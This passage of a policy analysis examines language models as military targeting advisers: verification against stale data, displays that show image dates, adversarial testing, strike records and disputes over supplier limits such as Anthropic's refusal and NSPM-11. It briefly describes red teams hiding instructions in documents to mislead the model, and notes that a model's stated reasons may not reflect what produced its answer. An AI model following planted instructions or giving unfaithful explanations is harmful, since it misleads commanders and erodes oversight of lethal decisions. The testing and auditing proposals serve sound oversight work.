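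Giving an officer more time to review a target would not help if the officer and the software relied on the same old data. If the database still listed a building as a military site years after it became a school, an officer could study the entry for an hour and still approve the target. A useful check needs a separate and recent source, as when a physician asks a family about allergies instead of rereading the notes. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

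### Displays, tests and records

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon displays that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. For a targeting adviser, the most valuable explanation may be as simple as the date of the latest image of each target. An ordinary program can show this date and block approval if the image is too old. In the US Army's transparency model, which separates a system's plan from its reasoning and its forecast, the date would belong with the reasoning. A fluent paragraph from a language model about why the target matters could distract from the date.

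Tests should include an active opponent. A red team could plant false reports, move decoys and hide instructions in documents while staff use the model under time pressure. It could then count the bad recommendations that reach the commander.

Records matter more in war because investigators may never reach the site. The Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. The data is easier to provide than the logic, because the reasons a language model writes may not be what produced its answer. A useful record would include the inputs, the model version, what the officer saw, how long they looked at it and what they changed. Such a record could show whether a language model was involved in the strike on Minab.

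None of this amounts to certification in the aviation sense. The senior review of autonomous weapons comes closest, but it does not cover advisory systems. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw the 2023 revision of the directive as a clarification that set no major new limits.

### Limits set by the supplier

A model's supplier can also restrict its use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Arms Control Association reports that on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 27 February, the day before the war began, he directed the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI accepted the new terms, according to Human Rights Watch.

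NSPM-11 then required the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that its forces depend on, or materially change it without government knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* links this clause to the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

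The government has a strong argument that it should decide, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a supplier that switched off a model during a battle could get soldiers killed. CSIS goes further and argues that the military should own such software, partly to protect it from the decisions of chief executives. The ban on unapproved changes would also help safety engineers by preventing unannounced updates that invalidate earlier test results.

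The argument for supplier limits is partly that the supplier has seen how its model fails and may know that it is not reliable enough to choose targets. A contract that permits "any lawful use" does not address this concern, because a use can be lawful but untested. The Pentagon's own AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. Under such a contract, the Pentagon must therefore still show that the model is fit for each use.

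It would help to separate a company's technical warnings about a model from its moral choices about what to sell. "We have not shown that this model can tell soldiers from civilians" is a technical warning, like the maximum speed in an aircraft's manual, and the department should have to answer it with evidence before exceeding that limit. "We will not help to build autonomous weapons" is a moral choice. A company can reasonably make that choice before signing a contract, and the government can reasonably buy from someone else. Punishing a company for its moral choice may also discourage other companies from giving technical warnings.

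Neither kind of limit works if nobody can check whether it is being followed. Amodei did not know what part, if any, his company's model had played in the strike on Minab, so Anthropic could hardly have known whether the military was keeping to its terms. Checking a supplier's limits on secret operations would require an inspector who has access to the records and answers to someone other than the commander or the company.
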